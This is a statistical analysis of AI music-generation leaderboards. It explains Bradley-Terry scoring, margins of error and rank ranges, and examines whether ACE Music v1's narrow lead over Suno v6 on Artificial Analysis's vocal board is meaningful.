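Music Arena, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere opened in 2025, works in nearly the opposite way. Anyone can take part after agreeing to a consent form. Visitors type their own prompt and hear two songs, so they vote knowing what they wanted. They can choose A, B, a tie or "both are bad". Artificial Analysis's rules don't let voters reject both songs, so even a comparison between two poor ones produces a winner.

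Many comparisons in a public contest produce no clear winner. *CMI-RewardBench* started with 2,800 records from Music Arena and kept 1,340 after removing failed generations, ties and cases where the voter rejected both songs.

Kim and colleagues set a lower listening requirement of 4 seconds per track, but the site logs when each listener presses play and pause. It also invites written comments and lets listeners download the track they prefer, which encourages them to pick a winner. In conference slides from the same year, Kim and colleagues reported that the median listening time for the first track was three times that for the second. Artificial Analysis can prevent such an imbalance from favouring any model by assigning the sides at random, but it doesn't mention the order in its methodology.

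The researchers published one complete record, which involves the original ACE-Step. The prompt asked for a Celtic punk song about Music Arena itself. Track A, from Riffusion FUZZ, lasted 192 seconds, and the listener played about 49 seconds of it in two sittings. Track B, from ACE-Step, lasted 30 seconds, and the listener heard all of it. The listener chose A for its much better sound but called it a close decision and noted that the style wasn't quite right. B was lower in quality and shorter, the listener wrote, but had likeable lyrics, which GPT-4o had written rather than ACE-Step. The vote alone would not have recorded these reasons. The comment also shows that hiding a track's length doesn't stop people from noticing it.

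Kim and colleagues planned to release Music Arena's votes every month, with anonymous codes that link the votes of one person. Outsiders could then check whether a handful of people cast most of them. Artificial Analysis's methodology has no comparable provision. Music Arena's voters may not be representative, however, because its creators expect them to be mostly American and unusually enthusiastic about AI. Artificial Analysis can choose its panel, so it could in principle get a more representative one.

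### How often two listeners agree

Votes on songs would mean little if listeners usually disagreed. Kim, Lee and colleagues ran a small test of agreement for *TuneJury*, in which two of the researchers independently listened to the same 30 pairs from Music Arena without seeing the original users' votes. One agreed with the original vote in 19 pairs (63%) and the other in 21 (70%). They agreed with each other in 26 (87%).

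If both researchers always picked a winner, these figures mean that all three people agreed on 18 pairs, both researchers chose the song the original user had rejected on 8, and the researchers split on the remaining 4. The 8 joint disagreements suggest that the users weren't simply voting at random on close calls. A user who wrote the prompt may have wanted something that an outsider couldn't hear. If so, Artificial Analysis's evaluators, who mostly judge songs made from other people's prompts, are in a position more like the researchers' than the users'. The two researchers, as colleagues on the same project, may also have similar ideas about good music.

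As the researchers say, thirty pairs are too few to support much more than that. The 95% interval for the first researcher's agreement with the users runs from about 46% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

*CMI-RewardBench* has more data. Where several of its annotators judged the same pair, two of them agreed on which track was the better music 72.4% of the time, based on 644 pairs of votes. When annotators later judged a separate set of 500 pairs again, they matched the original choice 75.2% of the time. If a share *q* of listeners prefers one song, two listeners chosen at random agree with probability

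*q*² + (1 - *q*)².

An agreement rate of 72.4% is what we would expect if every pair of songs split listeners about 83 to 17. Listeners are far from unanimous at that rate, but a single vote is clearly informative. Agreement may be lower for the leading models, because the annotators heard tracks from 23 generators, some far better than others, so many of their choices were probably easy.

Evaluators could agree about every pair of songs and still produce a close result between two models. ACE Music v1 could win 52 prompts in 100 and Suno v6 the other 48, all unanimously. The same result could also come from each pair of songs dividing the evaluators 52 to 48. In the first case, a user could gain a lot by learning which model suits which kind of song, while in the second the choice of model would hardly matter. Several votes on the same pair of tracks would distinguish these cases, but Artificial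 Analysis doesn't say how many evaluators hear each pair.

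## Turning votes into scores

The vocal leaderboard of 3 November was based on roughly 20,800 votes, each of which recorded only that one song beat another. Artificial Analysis turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry developed it independently in 1952 (Kovuru and Jannu, *CoArena*, 2026). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists sports, psychological measurement and machine learning among the model's uses.

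Each generator gets a single number for its strength. On the Elo scale, if two generators have scores *A* and *B*, the chance that the first beats the second is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* - *A*)/400)).

A model is expected to win 50% of comparisons against a model with the same score, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. Along a chain of models, score differences add up and the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of two to one and B beats C at three to two, then A should beat C at three to one, even if nobody has compared A with C.

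### Finding the scores that fit best

The scores come from a method called maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each vote, and multiplying these together gives the probability of all the votes. The best scores are the ones that make this product as large as possible. *W*ᵢⱼ is the number of times model *i* beat model *j*, and the product is

L = ∏ P(*i* beats *j*)^*W*ᵢⱼ,

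taken over every ordered pair of models. Zermelo proved that it has a single maximum and gave a simple procedure for finding it, according to *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026). There is one condition. Every model must be linked to every other by a chain of wins and a chain of losses. A generator that had never lost a vote would have no finite score, because raising it would always improve the fit.

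In a made-up example with three generators, A, B and C, evaluators cast 100 votes on each pair. With C's score fixed at 1000, the best fit gives B a score of about 1069 and A a score of about 1102.

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes expected from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 54.8–45.2 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 59.8–40.2 |
| A against C | 64–36 | 64.2–35.8 |

These scores make the 300 votes about 650 times as probable as they would be if all three generators were equally good. They also reproduce each generator's total wins. A won 55 + 64 = 119 votes, and the scores predict 54.8 + 64.2 = 119. The predicted totals also match B's 105 wins and C's 76.

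The fitted scores don't match each pair's result exactly because the three results are slightly inconsistent. On its own, a 55–45 split corresponds to a gap of about 35 points and a 60–40 split to about 70, which would put A about 105 points above C. But A's direct result against C, 64–36, corresponds to a gap of only 100. The fitted gap is 102, closer to the direct result because the estimate through B combines the errors of two comparisons.

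When every pair meets equally often, the scores rank generators by total wins. A generator can therefore finish first while losing to the runner-up head to head. If A lost to B 48–52 but beat C 70–30, and B beat C only 60–40, A would have 118 wins to B's 112. ACE Music v1 could in principle lead the board this way, by beating the weaker generators more heavily than Suno v6 does. The board doesn't show results for individual pairs, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

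### Why the order of the votes doesn't matter

Chess uses the same scale but adjusts the scores after every game. A player's new rating is

*R*′ = *R* + *K*(*S* - *E*),

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is the chance of winning that the old ratings implied, and *K* sets how far one game can move a rating. Recent games count for more, which makes sense for people, who improve and decline. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual language models, points out that a finished model has fixed abilities, so the order of its contests shouldn't matter.

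With the updating method, the order of the votes can matter a great deal. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 with *K* = 8, and A wins 55 of 100 votes. If all of A's wins come before B's 45, A finishes about 130 points behind B. Maximum likelihood puts A 35 points ahead regardless of the order.

Real votes arrive in a more mixed order, so the error is usually much smaller. Researchers can also shuffle the votes and average the results. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* did this 10,000 times with *K* = 8 for its Elo ratings, and also fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to the same kind of votes. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tested how sensitive Elo ratings were to order by reordering 1,000 simulated results up to 10,000 times.

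The choice of *K* also affects Elo scores. Michigan Engineering (2025) reported on a study in which Elo rankings depended heavily on how users configured the system, while the Bradley-Terry model had no such settings. The study recommended Bradley-Terry for large datasets with comparisons spread evenly across models. The vocal board fits that description well, since its models all have similar numbers of votes.

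Artificial Analysis says it uses the same rating method for music, images and video, though it describes the calculation most fully for images and video. It fits the ratings to all the votes at once, and according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, it recalculates the video ratings every hour. Because each recalculation uses all the votes, the company can later remove a bad vote and its entire effect on the ratings. For video, about one comparison in five is a check with an answer most people agree on, and the company discards all votes from any evaluator's session that fails these checks. The music methodology doesn't mention such checks.

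### The anchor

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 500 points to every generator's score would change none of the predictions. Artificial Analysis therefore sets the scale by fixing one model, the anchor, at 1000. On the vocal leaderboard, the anchor is MiniMax Music 3.0, which ranked ninth of thirteen on 3 November.

ACE Music v1's score of 1160 puts it 160 points above MiniMax Music 3.0, which it should beat about 72 times in 100. If Suno v6 were the anchor, ACE would score 1016 and MiniMax Music 3.0 would score 856, but the predicted win rates would stay the same. An older version of Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, from before Suno v6 joined it, used Google's Lyria 2 as the anchor. TTS Arena's *Ranking* page describes a board for synthetic speech that has no anchor and centres its scores on 1500. A score of 1160 on the vocal board can't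 be compared with 1160 on either of these boards.

A new entrant can change the scores of models already on the board, because votes comparing it with them are also evidence about them. Suppose a fourth generator, D, joins the example. It ties 50–50 with both A and B and beats C 60–40, with 100 votes on each pair. The new fit puts D at 1078 and leaves B at 1069, but A drops from 1102 to 1094. A's earlier votes haven't changed, but A did worse against D than its old score predicted, so the fit lowers its score.

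If a newcomer does unexpectedly well against the anchor, the other scores rise, because the fit would otherwise lower the anchor's score, which is fixed at 1000. Scores on a large board should move less than on this small one, since one newcomer supplies a smaller share of the votes. Judging by the lead 量子位 reported, Suno v6's score didn't move when ACE Music v1 joined.

### Margins of error

Another set of votes would give slightly different scores, and the 95% interval next to a score shows how much it might vary. If Artificial Analysis collected the votes again many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true score, provided the statistical model's assumptions hold. On 3 November, every interval on the vocal board was plus or minus 18 points, so Suno v6's ran from 1126 to 1162. The anchor, MiniMax Music 3.0, has no interval because its score is fixed, but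 listeners' opinion of it is as uncertain as their opinion of anything else on the board.

That uncertainty ends up in everyone else's interval. A model with about 3,000 votes has a random error of about 6 points from its own votes, and so does the anchor. The error in the distance between them is

√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points,

and 1.96 times that, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval, is about 17, close to the printed 18. An interval based only on the model's own votes, with every other score treated as exact, would be about plus or minus 12.

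In October 2026 Artificial Analysis changed its statistical method so that the intervals include the uncertainty in every other model's rating. In the three-generator example, A's interval would be plus or minus 49 points if B and C's scores were known exactly, but it widens to 57 because B's score is also an estimate. The older instrumental board suggests why a change was needed. It gave the original Eleven Music an interval of plus or minus 22 on 697 votes, but 697 coin tosses would give about 26, even without allowing for errors in the other models' ratings.

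Reducing the uncertainty from 18 points to 9 would take four times as many votes for every model, or over 12,000 each. Each interval gives the uncertainty in a model's score relative to the anchor, so the margin of error on the gap between ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 needs a separate calculation.

Boards can calculate these margins in two main ways. In the bootstrap, the operator draws a new set of votes at random from the old ones, refits the model, and repeats this many times to see how much the scores vary. The operator can instead calculate the margin directly from how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of its maximum. LMArena, the chatbot ranking now called Arena, switched to direct calculation, which helped make its software more than 30 times faster. Artificial Analysis doesn't say which method it uses.

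### Rank ranges

The board also gives each model a rank range, the places it could plausibly hold. On 3 November Suno v6 and v6-mini both had a range of 1–2, and Mureka V9.5 was alone in third place. Since October, the overall ranges have come from simulating the whole board. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish the details, but Kovuru and Jannu describe a common way to do it. They treat the fitted scores as true, simulate a new set of votes, refit the model and note each entrant's place. After many repetitions, each entrant's range covers the places where it usually finished.

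Arena uses a simpler rule that compares the intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. On the vocal board, this gives v6-mini a rank range of 1–3 and Mureka V9.5 a range of 2–3, because their intervals overlap between 1114 and 1120.

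The simulation rightly separates v6-mini and Mureka V9.5, even though their intervals overlap. For Mureka V9.5 to be better, v6-mini's score would have to be too high and Mureka's too low, by 30 points in total. The intervals also include a shared error that doesn't affect the order. If MiniMax Music 3.0 was lucky in its votes, for example, both models' scores are too low by about the same amount. The overlap therefore exaggerates the doubt about which model is ahead. The ranges on the genre rankings still come from the individual intervals, so they are likely to be wider than ranges from the simulation.

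Comparing models pair by pair can also produce false differences. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and if all were equally good, testing each pair separately at the 95% level would produce about four false differences. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) deals with this by making the intervals for the differences wide enough to all be right together. If all the intervals are right, every rank range is right too. Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether its 95% applies to the whole set of ranges or to each one separately. If it applies to each separately, the chance that at least one range is wrong is higher than 5%.

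### One strength for every kind of song

All of this assumes that each generator has a single strength across all prompts. Suppose A wins 60% of pop comparisons against B and 40% of hip-hop comparisons, with equal numbers of each. Their scores would be equal, so the predicted win rate would be 50%, which is wrong for both genres. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) avoids this by letting a model's strength vary with the prompt, so the order of two models can be clear for one kind of prompt and unresolved for another.

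Artificial Analysis's genre rankings have a similar purpose, but each uses fewer votes. If there were ten equally common genres, a model would have about 310 votes in each, so an interval of 18 points would widen to about 57.

Giving each model a single strength also underestimates how often the better of two closely related models wins. The economist Gérard Debreu gave a musical example in 1960. Two recordings of the same piece differ in only a few details, so listeners judge those details, and the better recording wins more often than its overall appeal would suggest. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. They multiplied the score difference between related models by a factor, and estimated that the best fit was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12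 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 model in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%.

Twelve of the thirteen models on the vocal board of 3 November had a sibling there, so the effect could be common. But it is small when the scores are close. If the factor of 1.26 applied to Suno v6 and v6-mini, their 12-point difference would act like 15 points, which would add less than half a percentage point to v6's expected win rate. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the chatbots. The effect also matters less for ACE Music v1, which had no sibling on that board. Between unrelated chatbots, the direct results agreed almost perfectly with those implied by shared opponents, but nobody has published the same test for songs.

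### Preferences that go in circles

A single score per model also can't represent circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 60–40, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair. This could happen with songs if a different quality stood out in each pair. For example, A might have better singing than B, B better lyrics than C, and C a better arrangement than A.

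Votes on chatbots contain some circular patterns. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examined 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models and found evidence that no single set of scores could describe the votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also found no consistent full order among the models it selected from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 still beat each of the others more than half the time, so first place can be meaningful even when the order below it is inconsistent.

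The circles don't seem to matter much in practice. Bakshi and colleagues found that models that allow for them were hardly any better at predicting new votes. The results for each pair would show whether the same is true of the vocal board.

The formula also leaves out anything else that might influence a vote, such as which track is on the left. In May 2026 Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported a bias towards the left-hand model in one group of votes. Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry model to measure this advantage and remove it from the scores. Randomising the sides, as Artificial Analysis does for images and video, is simpler, but it adds some noise.

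### Votes that aren't independent

The intervals treat every vote as independent. Artificial Analysis acknowledges in its image methodology that this could make them slightly too narrow if votes from one person, or on one prompt, tend to go the same way. They very probably do, because an evaluator's tastes and a generator's lucky outputs can both affect more than one comparison.

Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance in chatbot voting results was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce in their 2024 data and 1.13 times in their 2025 data. Accounting for this would widen intervals by 31% and 6%, turning 18 points into about 24 or 19. Some of the extra variation could come from other faults in the model. But chatbot voters are a large crowd who write their own prompts, while Artificial Analysis uses a closed panel and prepared tracks, so its votes may well be more closely related.

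If each track receives *m* votes and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the interval should be wider by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* - 1)ρ).

The 72.4% agreement rate in *CMI-RewardBench* corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between two listeners' votes on the same pair of songs. Votes on pairs that share only one song might have half that correlation, about 0.22. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish how many music prompts it uses. If it uses 1,000, as on its main text-to-video board, each track would receive about three votes, and the correlation would widen the interval from 18 points to about 22. With 200 prompts, each track would receive about fifteen votes, and the interval would be about 36 points.

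Those figures are probably too high, because some of the listeners' agreement came from large differences between generators, which the scores already account for. Kovuru and Jannu group the votes by judge when calculating the margins, so that a hundred votes from one person don't count as a hundred independent opinions. Artificial Analysis could do the same for evaluators and prompts, since it knows who cast each vote and on which tracks.

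## How large the 16-point lead over Suno v6 is

With a 16-point lead, ACE Music v1 is expected to win 52.3% of its comparisons with Suno v6. Few users would notice an advantage of this size. Someone who compared ten pairs of songs would have about a 43% chance of choosing ACE's song more often and about a 32% chance of choosing Suno's more often. Otherwise, they would choose each five times.

量子位 let its readers compare three pairs of songs blind, in math rock, K-pop and roots reggae, and gave the answers afterwards. The reporter found ACE's vocals more natural, especially in the K-pop song, but had trouble choosing several times. If ACE's true win rate is 52.3%, a reader would choose its song in at least two of the three pairs about 53% of the time. That would happen 50% of the time if the two models were equally good, so a reader's result is almost no evidence of which model is better.

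### Votes needed in a direct contest

Suppose evaluators compared only these two models, and ACE won 52.3% of the votes. With *n* votes, the margin of error on that share is about 0.98/√*n*. To rule out an even split at the usual 95% level, the margin has to be smaller than the 2.3 percentage points by which ACE is ahead, which takes

*n* = (0.98 / 0.023)² ≈ 1,800 votes.

That is just enough if the result comes out at exactly 52.3%. But if 52.3% is ACE's true win rate, the result will fall below that by chance about half the time, and the test will miss a real lead. Getting an 80% chance of detecting the lead requires about 3,700 votes.

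The vocal board probably has far fewer direct votes. If ACE received about 3,000 votes, spread evenly over 13 opponents, about 230 of them were against Suno v6. Winning 52.3% of those would mean about 120 wins and 110 losses, with a margin of error of 6.5 percentage points, or about 45 Elo points.

Most of the evidence for ACE's lead comes indirectly, from how the two models did against the other twelve. With an even schedule, a 16-point lead means ACE won about 67 more of its 3,000 comparisons than Suno v6 won of its own.

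### Two ways to calculate the error

Suno v6 scored 1144 plus or minus 18, based on 3,037 votes, when Artificial Analysis listed it first on 3 November. The press reports of ACE's 1160 points give no interval, vote count or rank range. Estimating the error on the lead therefore requires an assumption about ACE's votes. The simplest is that ACE had about as many votes as the other models, which would give it an interval of plus or minus 18 points too.

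One way to combine the two intervals is to treat them as separate, unrelated errors. The margin of error on the lead is then

√(18² + 18²) ≈ 25 points.

The lead could be anything from about -9 to 41 points, and the chance that ACE is really ahead is about 89%.

But the two errors are probably related, because each interval seems to include the anchor's error as well as the model's own. Adding the two intervals as above counts the anchor's error twice, when it should cancel out as one score is subtracted from the other.

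The 18-point margin beside Suno v6's score is the error on the gap between Suno v6 and the anchor, which each have about 3,000 votes. ACE also has about 3,000 votes, so the margin on its lead over Suno v6 should be about 18 points too. The lead could then be anything from -2 to 34 points, and the chance that ACE is ahead is about 96%.

### Why 18 points is the better estimate

Artificial Analysis doesn't publish the formula for its intervals, but three things on its boards suggest that they measure distance from the anchor. The simplest is that the anchor has no interval, as we would expect if the others measured distance from it.

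An older version of the Artificial Analysis instrumental board, apparently from before the October change of method, gave three models with about 3,000 votes each an interval of plus or minus 13 points. Models with about as many votes now have intervals of plus or minus 18. If the old intervals covered only a model's own error and the new ones add an equally large error for the anchor, the intervals should have grown by a factor of √2, from 13 to about 18.

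The company could also have widened the intervals for some other reason, such as allowing for votes that aren't independent. In that case the margin on the lead might be 25 points. The rank ranges, the third piece of evidence, help rule this out because they come from simulating the whole board and so depend on the errors between models.

On 3 November Mureka V9 was fourth with 1063 points, ahead of Lyria 3.5 with 1051 and Lyria 3 Pro with 1048. The board gives Mureka V9 a range of 4–5, which fits a margin of 18 points on each gap better than a margin of 25. With a margin of 25, both Lyria models would overtake Mureka V9 in about 6% of simulations, so its range should reach sixth place. With a margin of 18, this would happen in about 2%, too rarely to count if each range leaves out the most extreme 2.5% at either end. Lyria 3 Pro's range of 4–6 also fits a margin of 18.

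The same calculation suggests that the board would show a rank range of 1–2 for ACE and 1–3 for Suno v6, which has v6-mini close behind it. If so, the ranges would not settle whether ACE or Suno v6 is first.

Even with the smaller margin, ACE's 16-point lead falls short of the usual standard. A two-sided test at the 95% level, which checks for a difference in either direction, would require a lead of at least 18 points. If the models were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would appear about 8% of the time, or 22% of the time with the larger margin. ACE's lead would just pass a one-sided test, which checks only whether ACE is better, with the smaller margin. But that test is appropriate only for someone who chose the question before seeing the scores, and nobody had a reason to ask only about ACE.

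Although its lead misses the standard by 2 points, ACE is still much more likely to be the better model, at least to these evaluators. A large difference between the two is unlikely, because even a 34-point lead, the upper end of the interval, would mean winning only about 55% of comparisons.

The 96% also depends on having no prior opinion about which model is better. A sceptic who had given ACE a 10% chance of beating Suno v6 should now put that chance at about 72%.

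### If ACE had fewer votes

ACE was new to the board, so it may have had far fewer votes than the other models. Artificial Analysis doesn't say how many votes a model needs before it appears. The older instrumental board included one model with only 687 votes. Artificial Analysis now removes models from its image board if they have too few votes to rank reliably, though the threshold may be low.

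If ACE had 700 votes, its margin of error would be about twice Suno v6's, and the margin of error on its lead would be about 30 points.

| Assumption | Margin of error on the lead | Chance that ACE is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals measure distance from the anchor; ACE has about 3,000 votes | ±18 | 96% |
| Same, but votes are as interdependent as in Chatbot Arena's 2024 data | ±24 | 91% |
| Intervals are separate errors; ACE has about 3,000 votes | ±25 | 89% |
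| Intervals measure distance from the anchor; ACE has 700 votes | ±30 | 85% |

An uneven spread of votes could also be a problem, which is another reason to want ACE's vote count. Bradley-Terry suits evenly spread comparisons. In the study that Michigan Engineering described, Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when the numbers of comparisons were uneven.

More votes would reduce the error. If each model met all the others equally often, ACE and Suno v6 would each need about 3,900 votes for a 16-point lead to just pass the two-sided test, and about 8,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size. Artificial Analysis could settle the question sooner by pairing the top two more often, because each vote in a direct contest gives information about both models.

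### A different mix of genres

More votes of the same kind would not reveal whether the lead depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose ACE were 40 points ahead in some genres and 40 points behind in the rest. If the first group made up 70% of the prompts, its overall lead would be

0.7 × 40 - 0.3 × 40 = 16 points.

The lead would disappear if the two groups had equal numbers of prompts, even with the same two models. These figures are invented, and ACE may be slightly ahead in every genre, in which case the mix of prompts wouldn't matter.

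The genre rankings would be the natural place to check, but their margins of error are probably wide enough to hide a 40-point difference.

### Removing a few votes

Another way to test a narrow lead is to find how many votes would have to be removed to change the order. Huang, Shen and colleagues did this for several rankings of AI models in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two competitors. Then they removed the votes that contributed most and fitted the model again to confirm that the order had changed.

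On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and in each of the two votes the runner-up had lost to a much weaker chatbot. One user had asked how to make an installable Python package, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's clearly better in both cases. Upsets like these have a large effect because the Bradley-Terry model gives them a low probability.

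Huang and colleagues also tested Webdev Arena, where people judge AI-made web pages; Search Arena, for chatbots that search the web; and MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and mostly graduate students as judges. The vocal board's votes aren't public, so its row in the table is an estimate that assumes an even schedule and about 3,000 votes for ACE.

| Ranking | Votes removed to change first place | All votes | Share |
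|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Vocal board (estimate) | about 67 | about 23,800 | 0.3% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The estimate for the vocal board comes from ACE's 67 extra wins. Removing 67 of ACE's wins over Suno v6 would leave the two level. If evaluators had chosen Suno's song instead, about 34 changed votes would have been enough, because each would have taken a win from ACE and given one to Suno.

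The researchers suggest that expert judges and careful questions probably made MT-bench more robust. Artificial Analysis also vets its evaluators and reviews its prompts, but its leaderboard's estimated robustness is much closer to that of the public contests. A wider lead also makes a ranking harder to overturn. When Huang and colleagues took the second-placed model out of Chatbot Arena, which widened the gap at the top, they had to remove 38 votes instead of two to change the leader.

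Still, this test is very severe because it removes about 67 of ACE's roughly 120 wins over Suno v6 and none of its losses, which could hardly happen by accident. Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, a hundred times for each ranking. The leader stayed first in every trial for every ranking except the version of Chatbot Arena with human judges, where it stayed first in 77 of 100. On the vocal board, losing a random 1% of the votes would typically move ACE's lead by less than one point.

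More realistically, a single cause could affect many votes in the same direction. Suppose the board used 200 prompts, so each recording appeared in about fifteen comparisons. Suno v6 should win about 64% of its comparisons. If seven of its 200 recordings had a serious fault, such as a garbled opening line, and lost every time, it would have about 67 fewer wins, a difference as large as ACE's whole lead. Some of those faults would reflect real weaknesses in the model, but with only one recording per prompt, others could be bad luck.

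Private testing could have a similar effect, worth around 11 points by Arena's estimate, though there is no evidence that ACE did any.

### How the press read the margin

量子位 reported in its headline that a Chinese dark horse had beaten Suno on its first appearance. The article stressed ACE's 16-point lead and quoted an X post that read "R.I.P. Suno". It didn't mention a margin of error.

DoNews was more careful, at least by the end of its column, and came closer to what the votes support. The columnist conceded an element of chance, and wrote that the lead was not clear and that ACE still had work to do before it fully surpassed Suno.

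Both outlets also exaggerated how unusual the result was. 量子位 wrote that no model had ever beaten Suno's latest flagship on an Artificial Analysis ranking, and DoNews wrote that Suno had been on top for three straight years. But on the older instrumental board, Mureka V9 was first with 1177 points and Suno V5.5, the newest Suno model listed there, was second with 1171. Both had a rank range of 1–2, and Mureka's 6-point lead was even less conclusive than ACE's. ACE's result may still have been a first for music with vocals.

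IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column on Arena's chatbot rankings, treats any gap within the margin of error as a tie. In mid-November it called Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon joint first, although Carbon led by 4 points, 1526 to 1522. Under that rule, ACE and Suno v6 would also share first place.

The layout of a leaderboard may encourage headlines that treat the order as settled. Arena gives every model a different rank and shows the uncertainty in a separate column. Artificial Analysis does much the same with its rank ranges. A reporter who copies only the rank and the score leaves out how uncertain the order is.

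### After 18 November

The DoNews column of 18 November is the latest dated report of ACE in first place. There is no dated record of the order in late November or early December, so it is unclear whether ACE kept its lead.

New votes alone would probably not have changed the order. If both models had about 3,000 votes and then doubled their totals, Suno v6 would move back ahead less than 1% of the time. That is lower than the 4% chance that Suno is the better model, because the old votes, which favor ACE, still count. If Suno is better, the board could therefore show the wrong order for a long time. After the doubling, ACE's lead would have about a 70% chance of passing the two-sided test.

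Small changes in score are normal. A week after calling the two Gemini models joint first, IT之家 reported that the gap between them had grown from 4 points to 7, and still considered them close. A new model caused a bigger change that week, when Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place and pushed Meta's Muse Wonder down to fourth. ACE also displaced Suno v6 by joining the board with a higher score, and another new model could do the same to ACE.

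## How far behind the other generators were

Only Suno came close to ACE Music v1. Mureka V9.5, the highest-scoring model from any other company, was 58 points behind, more than three times as far as Suno v6. The table combines ACE's reported score of 1160 with the scores and rank ranges that Artificial Analysis listed on 3 November.

| Model | Score | Rank range before ACE joined | Points behind ACE | Comparisons ACE should win |
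|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1–2 | 16 | 52% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1–2 | 28 | 54% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 3 | 58 | 58% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 4–5 | 97 | 64% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 4–6 | 109 | 65% |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 4–6 | 112 | 66% |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 7–9 | 144 | 70% |
| Eleven Music v2 | 1002 | 7–12 | 158 | 71% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | 7–12 | 160 | 71.5% |
| Eleven Music | 999 | 8–12 | 161 | 72% |
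| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 998 | 8–12 | 162 | 72% |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 990 | 9–12 | 170 | 73% |
| Melodia v3 | 964 | 13 | 196 | 76% |

Mureka belongs to the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, Lyria to Google and Eleven Music to ElevenLabs.

The scores below ACE's predate its entry, so they may have changed slightly since. If a model won 5 percentage points fewer of its about 230 votes against ACE than its old score predicted, it would have 11 or 12 fewer wins, enough to lower its score by 2 or 3 points. Shifts of that size would hardly change the table.

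Melodia v3, the last-ranked model, should still beat ACE about one time in four. But a user would notice the difference between ACE and the lower half of the ranking much sooner than between ACE and Suno v6. Someone who compared ten pairs of songs from ACE and MiniMax Music 3.0 would have about an 87% chance of choosing ACE's song in more than half of them. If the other songs came from Suno v6, the chance would be 43%.

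### Which gaps are larger than the error

If ACE had about as many votes as the other models, the margin of error on each gap in the table is about 18 points, and only Suno v6 is within that margin of ACE. ACE leads v6-mini by 28 points, enough for about 99.9% confidence that it is ahead. If ACE had only 700 votes, the margin would be about 30 points, and v6-mini would also be too close to separate from ACE. Mureka V9.5 and everything below it would still be clearly behind.

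The older thirteen models fall into five groups, because only four gaps between neighbours exceed the same 18-point margin. Suno's two models come first, followed by Mureka V9.5 alone. Mureka V9 and the two Lyria models are next, 39 points lower. Six models from ElevenLabs and MiniMax follow, and Melodia v3 is last.

Four of the six ElevenLabs and MiniMax models scored between 998 and 1002. A 4-point lead means winning 50.6% of comparisons, and detecting it would take about 65,000 votes for each model, twenty times as many as they had. The scores are therefore not a sound basis for choosing between these four. Eleven Music v2.5 scored highest of the six, but it is clearly better than only the lowest-scoring model, MiniMax Music 2.5+.

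Some new versions scored only slightly higher than their predecessors. MiniMax Music 3.0 was 2 points ahead of version 2.6, and Eleven Music v2 was 3 points ahead of the original. These updates may have improved speed, price or control, which the ranking doesn't measure. Kunlun's Mureka showed a larger gain. V9.5, which the company released on 18 August according to 第一财经's *昆仑万维发布AI音乐生成模型Mureka V9.5* (2026), was 39 points ahead of V9.

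Suno's free model, v6-mini, was 30 points ahead of Mureka V9.5 and only 12 behind the flagship, v6, which Suno reserves for subscribers. The gap between Suno's free and paid models used to be much larger. rgb.ir's *Best AI for generating music*, an Iranian comparison of AI tools that apparently dates from August, records Artificial Analysis's scores from before v6 came out. The paid flagship, V5.5, then had 1171 points for vocal music, and the free model, v4.5-all, had 1089. With that 82-point gap, the paid model should win about 62% of comparisons, while v6 should beat v6-mini only about 52% of the time.

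### Missing models

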